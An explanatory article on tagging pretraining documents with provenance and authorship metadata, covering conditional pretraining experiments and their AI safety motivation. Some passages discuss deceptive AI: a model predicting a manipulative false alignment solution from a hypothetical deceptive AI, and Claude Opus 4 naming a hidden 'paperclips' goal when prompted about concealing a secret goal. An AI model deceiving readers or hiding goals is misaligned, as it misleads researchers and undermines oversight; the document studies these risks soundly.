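# Tagging pretraining documents with provenance and authorship metadata

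## What a pretrained model predicts, and why the author matters

In provenance tagging, a developer attaches a short label, or tag, to each document in a language model's training data. The tag gives some information about where the text came from and who or what produced it, such as a web address, a date, or a mark for "human" or "machine". During training, the model learns what kind of text tends to follow each tag, so a user can later put a tag in a prompt to request text of that kind.

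Such tags can be used to control style and quality. They also matter to AI safety researchers because AI systems now write a growing share of the public web. A model trained on web text therefore learns to imitate those systems as well as people, and a reader often cannot tell which a given output imitates. Whether a tag can settle this depends on what a language model does with a prompt.

### Predicting the next token

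Language models handle text in tokens, which may be short words, fragments of longer words or punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, the model estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Training runs the model over real documents and adjusts its internal parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so it is 0.69 when p is 50 percent and 4.6 when p is 1 percent. Over a very large body of text, a model gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match the real frequencies. For example, if "the" follows some passage 30 percent of the time, the best probability for "the" is 30 percent.

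This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. In later stages, the developer turns the base model into a chat assistant by training it to answer questions and follow instructions. A base model only continues documents. To produce text, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer prompt.

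Predicting text well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a model cannot reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some working equivalent of multiplication. It also cannot continue a forum thread well without some representation of the people writing in it, their goals and their ways of writing.

The prompt "My sourdough starter died again." has more than one reasonable continuation. On a baking forum, the next words might be "third one since march, pretty sure its the tap water". In an article written by an AI system, they might be "Don't worry, this is a common problem! Here are some key factors to consider." Which prediction is better depends on who was writing, and the prompt's five words give little evidence of that.

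The guess can be far from what the user intended. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the company's assistant model Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats", without the formatting that normally marks a chat. Instead of writing a poem, the model closed a quotation mark and continued with the metadata of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code and notes. Sentences like that one appear in such files, so the continuation was plausible for that source.

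### The source as a hidden variable

Probability theory has an exact way to write this down. Let f stand for the source of a text: the kind of author, the website, or any other fact about its origin. Then

p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

where the upright bar means "given" and the sum runs over all possible sources. The first factor is how likely the token is if the text comes from source f. The second is how likely source f is, in view of the context so far. Training text without tags never states f outright, so the model has only the context to go on, and its output is a blend of what the different sources would write.

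Suppose there are two sources, a person and a machine, and that after the sourdough sentence a person is 75 percent likely to be the author and a machine 25 percent. Suppose also that the next sentence opens with "Here" in 2 percent of human continuations and 30 percent of machine ones. Then

p("Here") = 0.02 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.015 + 0.075 = 0.09

The 9 percent probability of "Here" is wrong for both authors. If the software happens to draw "Here", the probability of a machine author rises from 25 percent to 0.075 / 0.09, or about 83 percent, because the machine author accounts for 0.075 of the 0.09. The rest of the text will then probably read like machine text, so a single random draw has nearly settled the author. If the context had identified the author as a person from the start, the probability of "Here" would have stayed at 2 percent. A tag is an attempt to supply that information.

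By Bayes' rule, the weight p(f | context) is proportional to p(f) × p(context | f), where p(f) is the share of the training text that comes from source f and p(context | f) is how likely that source is to produce such a context. The first factor changes as machines write more, and the second changes as they write better.

### Do models behave this way?

The formula is a theorem about probabilities, but whether a language model's outputs follow it is a disputed empirical question. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues at length for treating base models as predictors of their training data. It compares pretraining to teaching a system to predict what a set of cameras will show. Here the "camera" is the whole process by which people and machines write things, some of that writing reaches the internet, and a developer scrapes and filters it into a dataset.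 To predict the camera's output well, a model has to capture the world behind it, including the authors.

They call this an assumption and list alternatives. A language model might instead be a loose collection of heuristics, an agent with its own goals, or an agent that pretends to be a predictor while seeking power. Their main argument for the predictor is simplicity. A model that already represents the world well has very little left to learn to acquire the goal of predicting the next token, whereas a goal such as satisfying human preferences is complicated to specify. Training is therefore less likely to settle on a simpler substitute.

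Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues posted their version on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. One reader found the claim that a model infers hidden states of the world backwards from its prompt "extremely strong" and did not expect it to be true. According to the reply, no such inference need literally take place inside the network, and these notions are "just conceptual handles". This concession weakens the claim about mechanism, but the argument about authors still holds. That argument requires only that the model's probabilities match those that weighing the possible sources would produce, whether or not any part of the network does the weighing.

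Marks and colleagues later wrote a message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks, a harmless dice problem on heads and a plan to poison a city's water on tails, and had models continue it with the result of the flip. The assistant model Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants of the test, its base model typically gave each side about 50 percent, as a predictor of coin flips should. The test is narrow, but it suggests that the departure from prediction comes from later training, not pretraining. Marks and colleagues leave open how far assistants remain predictors.

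Evan Hubinger revisited the assumption in his late 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He judged that training on prediction alone had continued to produce predictors through substantial scaling, though he saw some chance that this would stop being true. He lowered his probability of a catastrophic problem from pretraining alone from 5–10 percent to 1–5 percent. He was assessing his own forecast, so his judgment is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

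### Why a strong prompt points to a machine

If base models are roughly predictors, the growth of machine text makes them more likely to predict what a machine would write. This is partly because the more articles machines write, the higher the chance that any given article is theirs. Hubinger and colleagues worry more about the effect of quality. Their example is "an exceptionally strong chess game". In 1990 the most likely explanation for such a game was a pair of exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a chess program.

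They expect the same to happen wherever machines come to outperform people. Someone who wants good work from a base model writes a prompt that implies good work, such as the title and abstract of a brilliant paper. The better the implied work, the stronger the evidence that its author is a machine.

By Bayes' rule, a prompt can make a machine author much more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that one training document in ten is machine-made. A prompt that people and machines would produce equally often leaves the probability of a machine author at 10 percent. If the prompt instead implies a quality that machine-made documents have fifty times as often as human ones, the odds of machine to human rise from 1:9 to 50:9, or about 85 percent for the machine, with the same training text. If the machine-made share of the corpus later rises to three in ten, the odds for that prompt become 150:7,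 or about 96 percent.

Hubinger and colleagues gave a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI the heading "The future of AI", let it write a short article, and then had it complete the words "This article was written by". The completion was "an AI writer". When the same words came directly under the heading, before any article, the completion was a person's name, Sophia. One reading is that the model's own bland prose had raised the probability of a machine author, much as "Here" did above. Hubinger and colleagues note that a line about authorship at the foot of an article may itself be typical of machine-made pages, and that OpenAI's further training after pretraining may have inclined the model to call itself an AI. They also got different outputs when they tried again later, so this single sample illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

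### Why they would rather have a human author

Hubinger and colleagues think text by people, even rare and unusual people, is "likely to be fairly safe" to imitate, but that we can't assume this about text by AI systems in general. In their extreme example, a user prompts a model for a full solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, dated one year in the future. People are very unlikely to solve the problem in a year. Another explanation for such a text is that a deceptive AI published a false solution to manipulate its readers. A model that gave this explanation enough weight would write its best guess at the manipulative text.

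This matters even if the model itself is not very capable. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a human researcher who tries his hardest to act as a hostile superintelligence would. His advice would be untrustworthy even though he is only human. It is enough for the model to assign some probability to such an AI being the author, even if the training text contains no output from one.

No experiment supports this judgement about where danger lies. Human writing contains plenty of fraud and cruelty, and a great many stories about murderous machines. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about keeping its secret goal hidden, the model gave the goal as "making paperclips", a stock motive from stories of AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that later training instilled this goal, and attribute it to depictions of AI in the pretraining text.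 People invented that motive, so a tag for human authorship would not screen it out. Human authorship more plausibly guarantees a limit on ability, because a novelist can describe a superintelligent schemer but can only give it schemes that a person could think up.

Hubinger and colleagues accept that this ceiling has a drawback. If a prompt asks for something no conceivable group of people could produce, a human author becomes very unlikely, and the model will predict a machine author whatever the user intended. They advise asking for no more than the model can do, since a more ambitious prompt makes a machine author more likely without any benefit.

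### Marking text with its date and address

A user can try to fix the source by naming it in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues gave another GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and got an essay that opened with regret that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote the opening of a report that purported to present a full solution. Adding the source did not seem to have the same effect on a base model. A deeper weakness is that anyone can type an institution's name at the top of a page, and the training text contains many pages that mention the *New York Times* but did not appear in it.

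So they propose training the model on text that the developer has marked with its date and web address. A prompt could then include the address nytimes.com in the same place the developer put addresses during training. They mainly had in mind prompting for a real post from a future date on a serious research forum. Without the marks, the model might instead produce a present-day post that pretends to come from the future, or a parody from another site. The mark is still only evidence of a text's origin, since someone could have mislabelled the text or a capable enough AI could have faked the mark, but it is much stronger evidence than a name in the running text. They also sketch a layout that would let a user read the model's estimate of a text's date and address.

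Dates and addresses are only indirect evidence of authorship. A page from 1995 almost certainly has a human author, but a page posted on an open platform last week might have a human or machine author. A human or machine tag gives the author type directly. In the formula, the tag is added to the context, in the hope that p(human | context, human tag) is close to 1.

A human tag in the prompt may not be enough to make the model predict a human author. The rest of the prompt may suggest a kind of work that mostly came from machines in the training text, and the tag then has to outweigh that evidence. The model also learns how strongly a human tag indicates a human author from the documents that carry it, and some of those may be machine text that a developer mislabelled by accident or that somebody deliberately passed off as human.

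## Attaching a tag to a document and training on it

When a tag is placed in front of a document, the model still learns to predict the document's tokens, but the tag becomes part of the context for every prediction. This is called conditional pretraining, or metadata conditioning when the tag is a fact about the document, such as its web address, date or author. The best-studied tags are web addresses, topic labels and quality scores, so the results apply only by analogy to tags that mark a document as written by a human or a machine.

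### The objective with and without a tag

Write a document as the tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T. Ordinary pretraining adjusts the model to lower the total penalty

L = −Σ_t log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

With a tag f in front of the document, the penalty becomes

L_f = −Σ_t log p(x_t | f, x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The model still predicts the same tokens, but it is now trained directly to predict text given a stated source. When a user later puts f at the start of a prompt, the output depends on the conditional probabilities that this training shaped.

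The tag is a string of tokens, so the developer has to decide whether the model's predictions of the tag count towards the penalty. If they do, the total gains a term −log p(f), and the model learns how common each tag is. For example, if one document in ten carried a machine tag, the model would learn to give that tag a probability of 10 percent at the start of a document. The developer can instead leave the tag out of the penalty, which engineers call masking. The model then learns to use tags but gets no training in producing them.

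Recent academic work mostly masks the tag. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) masked it in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* because training on it slightly hurt results in their preliminary experiments. Practice elsewhere varies. The AI company StepFun put a readable metadata string in front of documents when it pretrained a 196-billion-parameter model on 17.2 trillion tokens (*Step 3.5 Flash*, 2026). It included the string in the training loss for about 3.8 trillion tokens, then masked it.

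The method goes back at least to 2019, when Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL, a language model whose training documents began with "control codes" such as the domain a text came from. Users could then choose a code to control the kind of text the model generated. Grover, a news model from the same year, had separate fields for an article's domain, date and author. Later researchers conditioned models on timestamps, document language and quality scores.

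### What the tag is made of and where it goes

The simplest tag is a plain string. Gao and colleagues put "URL: en.wikipedia.org" and a blank line before the document, which requires no change to the model or its vocabulary. But anyone can type the same string, and a web page may happen to contain it. A reserved token avoids this because it is a vocabulary item that ordinary text can never produce, so only the developer can insert it.

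Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, combined the two by putting ordinary text, such as a web address, between one new token that marks the start of the tag and another that marks its end. A typed imitation of the tag lacks these markers, provided that the developer's software never converts typed text into them. (Some designs go further and feed the signal to the model through a separate channel.) The model can also use the meaning of the words in a readable tag, whereas a single reserved token starts with no meaning and acquires one only from the documents that carry it.

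One tag per document suits a web address, but when a long document is split for training, the later pieces go untagged unless the tag is repeated. Fan and colleagues split long documents into sequences of up to 4,096 tokens and put the tag at the start of each. Authorship, unlike a web address, can change within a page. A person's article may come with a machine-written summary, and bots may write some of the replies in a forum thread. A single authorship tag would be wrong about part of such a page.

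Tags can also apply to parts of a document. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives each segment of text a signal of −1, 0 or +1, and *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) tags single tokens. The second study replaced some training tokens with predictable substitutes, which damaged the model, and then tested two remedies at the replaced positions. Masking the substitutes, which removes them from the loss, recovered none of the damage. Keeping them in the loss and adding a mark to their input recovered about 40 percent. This is probably because a bad token does most of its harm as context for later predictions, and masking leaves it in that context. The study used corrupted tokens, not machine-written passages, but the same reasoning applies to a page of mixed authorship. If a developer only masks the machine-written parts, the model still learns to continue from them as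 if they were ordinary text.

The tag can also come after the document. The model then reads the whole text before predicting the tag, which trains it to recognise a source. A tag in that position cannot serve as a request for text in the usual way, because the text is already finished when the model reaches the tag.

Some developers attach many facts at once. In *JT-Safe*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company China Mobile continued pretraining a 35-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens of text tagged with fields including time, place, author, subject, website or journal, type of dialogue, intended audience and safety risks. They wanted the model to learn, for instance, that an author's affiliation affects how credible a claim is. Their finished model scored 1.79 percent higher on average than a similar-sized Qwen model on safety and trustworthiness tests. They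 also added a lot of industrial text and did their own later training, so this comparison cannot show how much the tags contributed.

### Web addresses in the MeCo experiments

Gao and colleagues named their method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". They motivate it with web pages about Tim Cook, the head of Apple, which range from the joke "Tim doesn't cook anymore" to plain biography. Ordinary pretraining treats these pages alike. MeCo tags each page with the domain from its URL, which most web corpora already record, so no extra labeling is needed.

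For the first 90 percent of training, every document carries its tag, and only the document's own tokens count towards the loss. For the last 10 percent, called the "cooldown", the model trains on different documents without tags, so that it works normally for users who supply no address. The cooldown continues from the model and learning-rate schedule of the first stage.

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. They tested the models on ten sets of questions covering science, common sense and general knowledge, with five worked examples before each question and no web address in the prompt. Ordinary pretraining averaged 55.7 percent and MeCo averaged 56.7 percent. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7 percent, so MeCo matched it with 33 percent less data.

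The gain varied by benchmark. MeCo scored 5.2 points higher on one set of science questions and 1.6 points lower on questions about social situations. The gain also appeared with other model sizes and corpora but was often smaller, at 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.6 points for models with 3 billion and 8 billion.

Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate the noise, they took one ordinary model that was 90 percent trained and finished its training three times on different data. The averages varied by about 0.1 points. Because the three runs shared most of their training, this probably understates how much independent runs would differ.

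When Gao and colleagues left out the final untagged stage and tagged every document, the average score on prompts without an address fell to 50.3 percent, well below ordinary pretraining. On one set of common-sense questions, the score dropped from 64.8 to 37.2 percent. A prompt without an address is unlike anything in such a model's training. Mixing in 10 percent untagged documents throughout training gave 56.4 percent, nearly as good as putting them at the end. An untagged stage of 20 percent worked as well as one of 10 percent, and 30 percent was slightly worse.

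Gao and colleagues then tested what about the address mattered. They replaced each domain with a random string, shared by all pages from that site, and the average stayed at 56.7 percent. Short topic descriptions written by another model gave 56.6 percent, though producing them took about as much computing as training the model. This suggests that the tag helps by grouping related documents, whatever text is used as the tag.

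The size of the groups seems to matter too. With only the ending of the address, such as "org", the average was 56.2 percent. Keeping just the most frequent 0.2 percent of domains, which cover 42 percent of the text, and marking the rest "unknown" gave 56.4 percent. Both are better than no tag but worse than the full domain. A human tag and a machine tag would create only two very large groups. The grouping result also means that the word "human" in a tag guarantees nothing, because the tag will come to stand for whatever its documents have in common.

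The researchers suggest two possible mechanisms but tested neither. The model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or it may build a more orderly representation of the corpus without learning which sources are useful.

### Steering with real and invented addresses

Web addresses still affect the MeCo model even though its training ends with untagged text. For each set of questions, Gao and colleagues made up a fitting address, such as www.factquizmaster.com for science questions, and put it in front of the prompt. They chose the addresses without trial and error to avoid tuning them to the test. The MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2 percent, while the ordinary model's rose by 0.1 points.

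The effect was larger when the prompts contained no worked examples. On common-sense questions, the MeCo model scored 54.7 percent with no address, 53.6 percent with the address of the anonymous message board 4chan, and 60.9 percent with the address of a real trivia site, factmonster.com. Worked examples let the model infer what kind of answer to give, and without them the address is one of its few clues.

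They also generated 4,096 texts from each model, with and without en.wikipedia.org in front, and scored them with a classifier for toxic comments. Adding the address reduced toxicity in the ordinary model as well, since mentioning Wikipedia in plain text already makes encyclopedic writing more likely. The reduction was larger in the MeCo model, whose toxicity with the address was a fraction of the ordinary model's without it.

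The result with invented addresses is useful for steering the model but worrying for provenance. No training document came from factquizmaster.com, so the model must have responded to the words in the name. A random code worked equally well for training efficiency but would have made this kind of steering impossible. Because a readable tag can work for a source that does not exist, the output does not show whether the model is drawing on documents from a real source or on the associations of a name.

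### Which tags speed up training

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, at the Swiss university EPFL, tested several kinds of tag under the same conditions. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave 90 percent of documents a tag and 10 percent an empty one, and mixed the two evenly throughout training so the model could handle untagged prompts at any point.

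Fan and colleagues found that a model trained on documents tagged with their web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Scores from 0 to 5 for educational quality did not help, and neither did labels for topic and format (576 combinations). Adding quality scores or topic labels to the address removed its benefit. The researchers suspect that their predefined categories conflicted with the groups the model was forming from the addresses.

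Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce Gao and colleagues' gain. Their version of MeCo averaged 46.7 percent with worked examples in the prompt, the same as ordinary pretraining. They name the two teams' different training data, models and test software as possible reasons. Both teams found a benefit from addresses in some form, so the general effect looks real, but its size depends on choices that neither team fully explained.

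The topic and format labels did help with steering. Fan and colleagues used a technique called guidance, which compares the model's raw scores for each possible next token with and without the tag, and exaggerates the difference. If s₀ is a token's score without the tag and s_f its score with it, the model samples according to

s = s₀ + γ(s_f − s₀)

where γ = 1 is an ordinary request and a larger γ strengthens the tag. They gave the models openings of health articles to finish and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the results out of 10. With γ at 1.5 and a tag for health articles, the rating of the model that had trained on such tags rose from 8.01 to 9.07, while an ordinary model given the same words went from 7.75 to 7.66.

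The tagged model did not always do better. On history prompts with a high-quality tag, it scored 6.45 under guidance, while the ordinary model scored 7.04. Too much guidance also produces nonsense. With a fashion-blog tag and γ = 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated for his taste in makeup. This kind of steering controls a text's subject and style but does not make it more accurate.

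A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), revised the conclusion that only addresses speed up training. It gave the quality score an extra digit and replaced the 576 fixed topic labels with open-ended descriptions. With the finer quality score, the model again matched the 100-billion-token baseline after 60 billion tokens, and with the finer topics it needed 80 billion. The coarse versions still made no difference, so the speedup depended on how finely the tag divided the corpus. Combining the address with the fine quality score made training faster at the start but brought no final gain.

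Tagging documents with only the domain gave a test average of 47.2 percent, and using only the rest of the path gave 46.9 percent, compared with 47.7 percent for the full web address and 46.7 percent for ordinary pretraining. The path often contains words from the page's title, which the model can copy, so the training loss falls quickly. That faster drop does not lead to better answers. The opening "https" sequence lowered the loss almost as fast as the full address, but the test average was only 46.6 percent.

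Tags after the document gave a smaller benefit, and the best of them matched the baseline after 80 billion tokens. The coarse quality score did better than the fine one, the opposite of the result for tags placed before the document. The model learned to predict the two-digit score very accurately, and Fan and colleagues think learning to do this hindered its other skills.

One of their tests addressed authorship more directly, though only among human authors. They trained a small classifier to identify which of 13 writers wrote each of 2,157 *Guardian* articles, using the language model's internal activity. The classifier did best on models trained with web addresses or fine-grained topic tags, and worst on the ordinary model. So training with tags that never named a writer still led the model to represent differences between writers more clearly.

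This evidence suggests that a tag marking a document only as human-written or machine-written is probably too coarse to make pretraining more efficient. Coarse topic labels could still steer a model, so the case for tagging authorship has to rest on control rather than efficiency.

### Short prompts and guessing the source

A model that usually sees a text's source stated may get less practice at inferring it. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial text whose source they controlled. They generated strings from context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules. A string starts as one symbol, and in each of five rounds, rules replace every symbol with two or three others. Each round used one of two rule sets, so a text could come from any of 2⁵ = 32 grammars.

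The tag stated which rule set had applied in the first one, three or all five rounds. Half the training strings had a tag and half had blanks in its place. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a string without a tag and checked whether the string it completed obeyed the rules. These are the shares of correct strings, by the length of the prompt:

| Rounds stated in the training tag | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
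|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Given five tokens, models trained with detailed tags almost always failed. They recovered with 25 tokens, and those trained with moderately detailed tags did better than the model trained without tags. Higuchi and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal activity. For models trained with detailed tags, these classifiers did no better than chance after five tokens, but most of their disadvantage had disappeared after 50.

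The explanation treats the model's prediction as a sum over possible sources, where each term multiplies the probability of the continuation given the source by the probability of that source given the text so far. A tagged document trains only the first factor, because the tag already identifies the source. Only the untagged half of the documents trains the model to infer the source from the text. When a prompt is long, the source is easy to infer, and the model benefits from its better first factor. When a prompt is short, the model infers the source poorly, which makes its prediction worse.

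Higuchi and colleagues measured the penalty on untagged text and found that all the models scored almost the same, even at the positions where some of them could not finish a string. They attribute this to gains in the first factor offsetting losses in the second, but the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly to fully explain the result.

The pattern fits the web experiments, where Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that addresses raised the average by 1.1 points with five worked examples in the prompt and by only 0.2 with none. A two-valued authorship tag is most like the tag for a single round, which also had two values and did almost no harm on short prompts, although the results for that case varied widely between trials. This is only mildly reassuring, because the grammars are far simpler than real language. A developer who expects people to use the model without tags still has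 a reason to leave more than a small share of documents untagged.

### What a tag can teach

A tag is useful for predicting a text only if it adds something that the text so far does not already reveal. Information theory has a measure for this. The entropy H(Y | C) is the lowest average penalty that any model could reach when it predicts a continuation Y from a context C. If the model also sees the tag F, the lowest possible penalty is H(Y | C, F). The difference is the conditional mutual information

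I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

An appendix to *Steerable by Design* proves that a tag can lower the best achievable penalty by exactly this amount. The amount is never negative, and it is zero when the continuation and the tag are statistically independent given the context.

In the sourdough example, we can score a model only on whether the next word is "Here". A model that predicts "Here" at the overall rate of 9 percent has an average penalty of 0.303. With a correct tag, the average penalty is 0.098 on human text and 0.611 on machine text, or 0.226 overall when three authors in four are human. The tag therefore lowers the average penalty by about 0.076.

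These reductions in loss add up over a document, but the tag helps less as the text goes on because each token gives the model more evidence about the author. The total reduction can never exceed the uncertainty about the tag. For a tag with two values, that is at most log 2, or 0.69, however long the document is. Gao and colleagues' ordinary model had an average loss of about 2.6 per token, or roughly 2,600 over a thousand-token page. A perfectly accurate human or machine tag would reduce that by less than 0.03 percent.

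A tag that only slightly improves the model's predictions can still have a large effect on what it writes, since a single opening word can determine how the rest reads. Tags also have effects in training that mutual information doesn't explain. When Fan, Hashemi and colleagues put the same five blank tokens in front of most sequences, the test average rose from 46.7 to 47.1 percent, even though the tokens carried no information about any document.

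A model learns little from an authorship tag when the text already makes the authorship obvious. If an article opens with a chatbot's stock phrases, the model can identify the text as machine-written from the first sentence and ignore the tag after that without making its predictions worse. If the labels are accurate, the tag and the text also agree in every such document. Training then includes no examples of a human tag on plainly machine-like text, so the model doesn't learn which to follow when they conflict.

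Undetectable authorship gives the same result for the opposite reason. Suppose machines wrote recipes that were statistically identical to human ones. The best predictions would be the same after a human tag as after a machine tag, so asking for a human recipe would change nothing. This would be harmless for recipes, because an exact match also means that machines write nothing people would not.

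However, real machine text rarely matches human text exactly. It may pass a detector, a classifier that judges authorship from the text alone, and still differ in ways that a large model picks up in pretraining. An accurate tag then does teach the model something. If the difference appears only in rare passages, such as a subtly false step in a long technical argument, the tag reduces the average loss very little and the model has few examples to learn from.

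A model therefore learns most from an authorship tag when the text reveals its author slowly, as in a blog post whose first lines could have been written by a person or a machine. For a human tag to work on the future alignment research that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, the model would have to generalize from ordinary pages, where people and machines wrote differently enough for the tag to matter.

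## Asking for a kind of text by its tag

A tag at the start of a prompt stays in the context and shifts the model's probabilities for every token of the output. Because the software draws those tokens at random, a single output is weak evidence that the request worked. Researchers instead generate many outputs and score them with a classifier or a set of rules. For K outputs x₁, …, x_K that a model wrote after tag f, the average score is

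S(f) = (1/K) Σ_i s(x_i)

where s(x) is the score of one output, such as the probability that it is toxic. They compare S(f) with the average for a model that trained without tags. Most of these experiments used tags for quality or harm, so they bear on human and machine tags only by analogy, as the results for web addresses do.

### Good and bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues ran the founding experiment in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). A model that learns to predict web text also learns to produce the insults, private details and careless code in it. Developers usually deal with this after pretraining, but large models unlearn slowly. Removing the unwanted text before pretraining makes the model somewhat less capable. Korbak and colleagues wanted a model to learn from such text without imitating it.

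They set three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding private data such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the PEP 8 style guide. For each task, they trained small models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. They split every document into sentences, or into lines for code, and scored each segment. A classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic, a detector counted items of private data per character, and a style checker counted PEP 8 violations per character.

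A threshold turned each score into a good or bad tag, a reserved token placed in front of the segment. For private data and code, one detected item was enough for the bad tag. For toxicity, a sentence got the good tag only if the classifier estimated its probability of being toxic at below about 0.06 percent. Only about 5 percent of sentences qualified, so most sentences with a bad tag were harmless.

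The model trained on tags and text together, and its predictions of the tags counted towards the training loss. Tagging each segment worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. The researchers left a random 1 percent of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's predictions of ordinary text.

They began each generation with the good tag. For the toxicity and private-data tasks, they set the probability of both tags to zero so that neither could appear later in the output. Only the first sentence therefore came directly after a tag, and that one tag had to guide the rest.

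### Five ways to use the same scores

Korbak and colleagues compared this method, which they call conditional training, with four others:

- Filtering dropped documents whose average score fell below a threshold and trained repeatedly on the rest.
- Unlikelihood training kept all the text but taught the model to lower the probability of tokens in low-scoring segments.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplied each segment's share of the training signal by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score and β controls how much the score matters.
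- Advantage-weighted regression did much the same for single tokens, after subtracting the score that the model expected at that point.

They then drew 4,096 samples from each model with no prompt except the good tag, if the model had one. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for conditional training, about 13 times lower. To check whether the models had lost ability, they measured how far each model's probabilities differed from those of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model. No other method beat conditional training on both measures in any of the three tasks.

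Filtering came closest and produced the fewest style violations in code, but it lost more ability than any other method on private data and code. The two regression methods reduced unwanted text only slightly and still lost ability. Unlikelihood training did well only on toxicity.

Conditional training scored about the same as ordinary pretraining on eight language-understanding tasks (71.4 against 72.1 for the toxicity models, and 72.5 against 72.1 for the private-data models). It did worse on a test of writing working programs, and its outputs were somewhat less varied.

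In this experiment, the same scorer assigned the tags and graded the outputs, so a model could do well by writing text that the scorer wrongly accepts. Provenance tags can have the same problem. If a developer labels training documents with a detector and then uses that detector to test the tag for human-written text, a good result shows only that the tag produces text the detector classifies as human.

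### Tags from the start or at the end

Fine-tuning, or further training a pretrained model, would take less compute to teach a model its tags. Korbak and colleagues tested this by introducing the tags only after 50 or 90 percent of ordinary pretraining. On private data, the average score was 0.0013 with tags throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with tags in the last half, and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth.

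The fine-tuned model also leaked as much private data after one round of adversarial prompts as the fully tagged model did after ten. One difficulty with starting to tag late is that the model has not yet learned to use the new tokens. Its output got noticeably worse for about the first 100 million tokens of training after they were introduced.

They explain the gap by saying that learning good behaviour from the start is easier than unlearning bad behaviour. The comparison covers only supervised fine-tuning on tagged text. They also tried reinforcement learning, the method behind most chat assistants, but left it out because their results were not competitive. So the experiment does not show that using tags from the start works better than the best later training.

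Korbak and colleagues note that a follow-up project, Google's PaLM 2, got good results on toxicity with only a fraction of its pretraining data tagged. Other researchers have since replaced the two tags with finer grades, trained much larger models, and used quality tags to make models more capable as well as better behaved.

### Labelling poor text instead of removing it

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents from 1 to 5 for writing, expertise, educational value, accuracy and concision, give an overall grade, and write a critique of a sentence or two. They then put either a label from "low" to "high" or the critique at the start of each document. The labels were ordinary text, not reserved tokens.

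In one experiment, they further trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on 95 billion tokens, on either mathematics or code. At test time, they put each label in turn before the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP.

| Label in the prompt | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
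|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained without labels | 43.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 |
| None | 48.2 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 40.1 |
| Low | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| Medium-low | 48.5 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| Medium | 52.1 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| Medium-high | 49.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| High | 49.4 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 |

In mathematics the labels worked roughly as their names suggest, and asking for low quality produced much worse answers. In code the "high" label did worse than the middle ones. Cui and colleagues chose the best label for each test after seeing the results, which a user facing a new problem cannot do, so their headline gains somewhat overstate the benefit.

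They also trained a model on a general mixture of data in which only the mathematics and code carried labels. With no label in the prompt, it averaged 46.8 percent over eight tests, the same as a model trained without labels. With "medium-high" in the prompt, it averaged 53.1 percent, so nearly all the benefit came from including the label in the prompt. This differs from MeCo, where training with web addresses helped even on prompts without one.

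To compare tagging with filtering, Cui and colleagues trained models on mathematics text from only the top grade, the top two grades or the top three. All the text kept its labels, so the runs differed only in how much lower-graded text they included. Including more lower-graded text gave better results at nearly every amount of compute. The model trained on only the top grade eventually got worse with further training, probably because it had exhausted a small set of documents and begun to overfit.

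Korbak's filtered models also repeated a smaller set of documents to reach the same number of tokens. Both experiments therefore show that training on labelled poor text is better than repeating a small amount of good text, but this may not hold for a developer with plenty of fresh good text.

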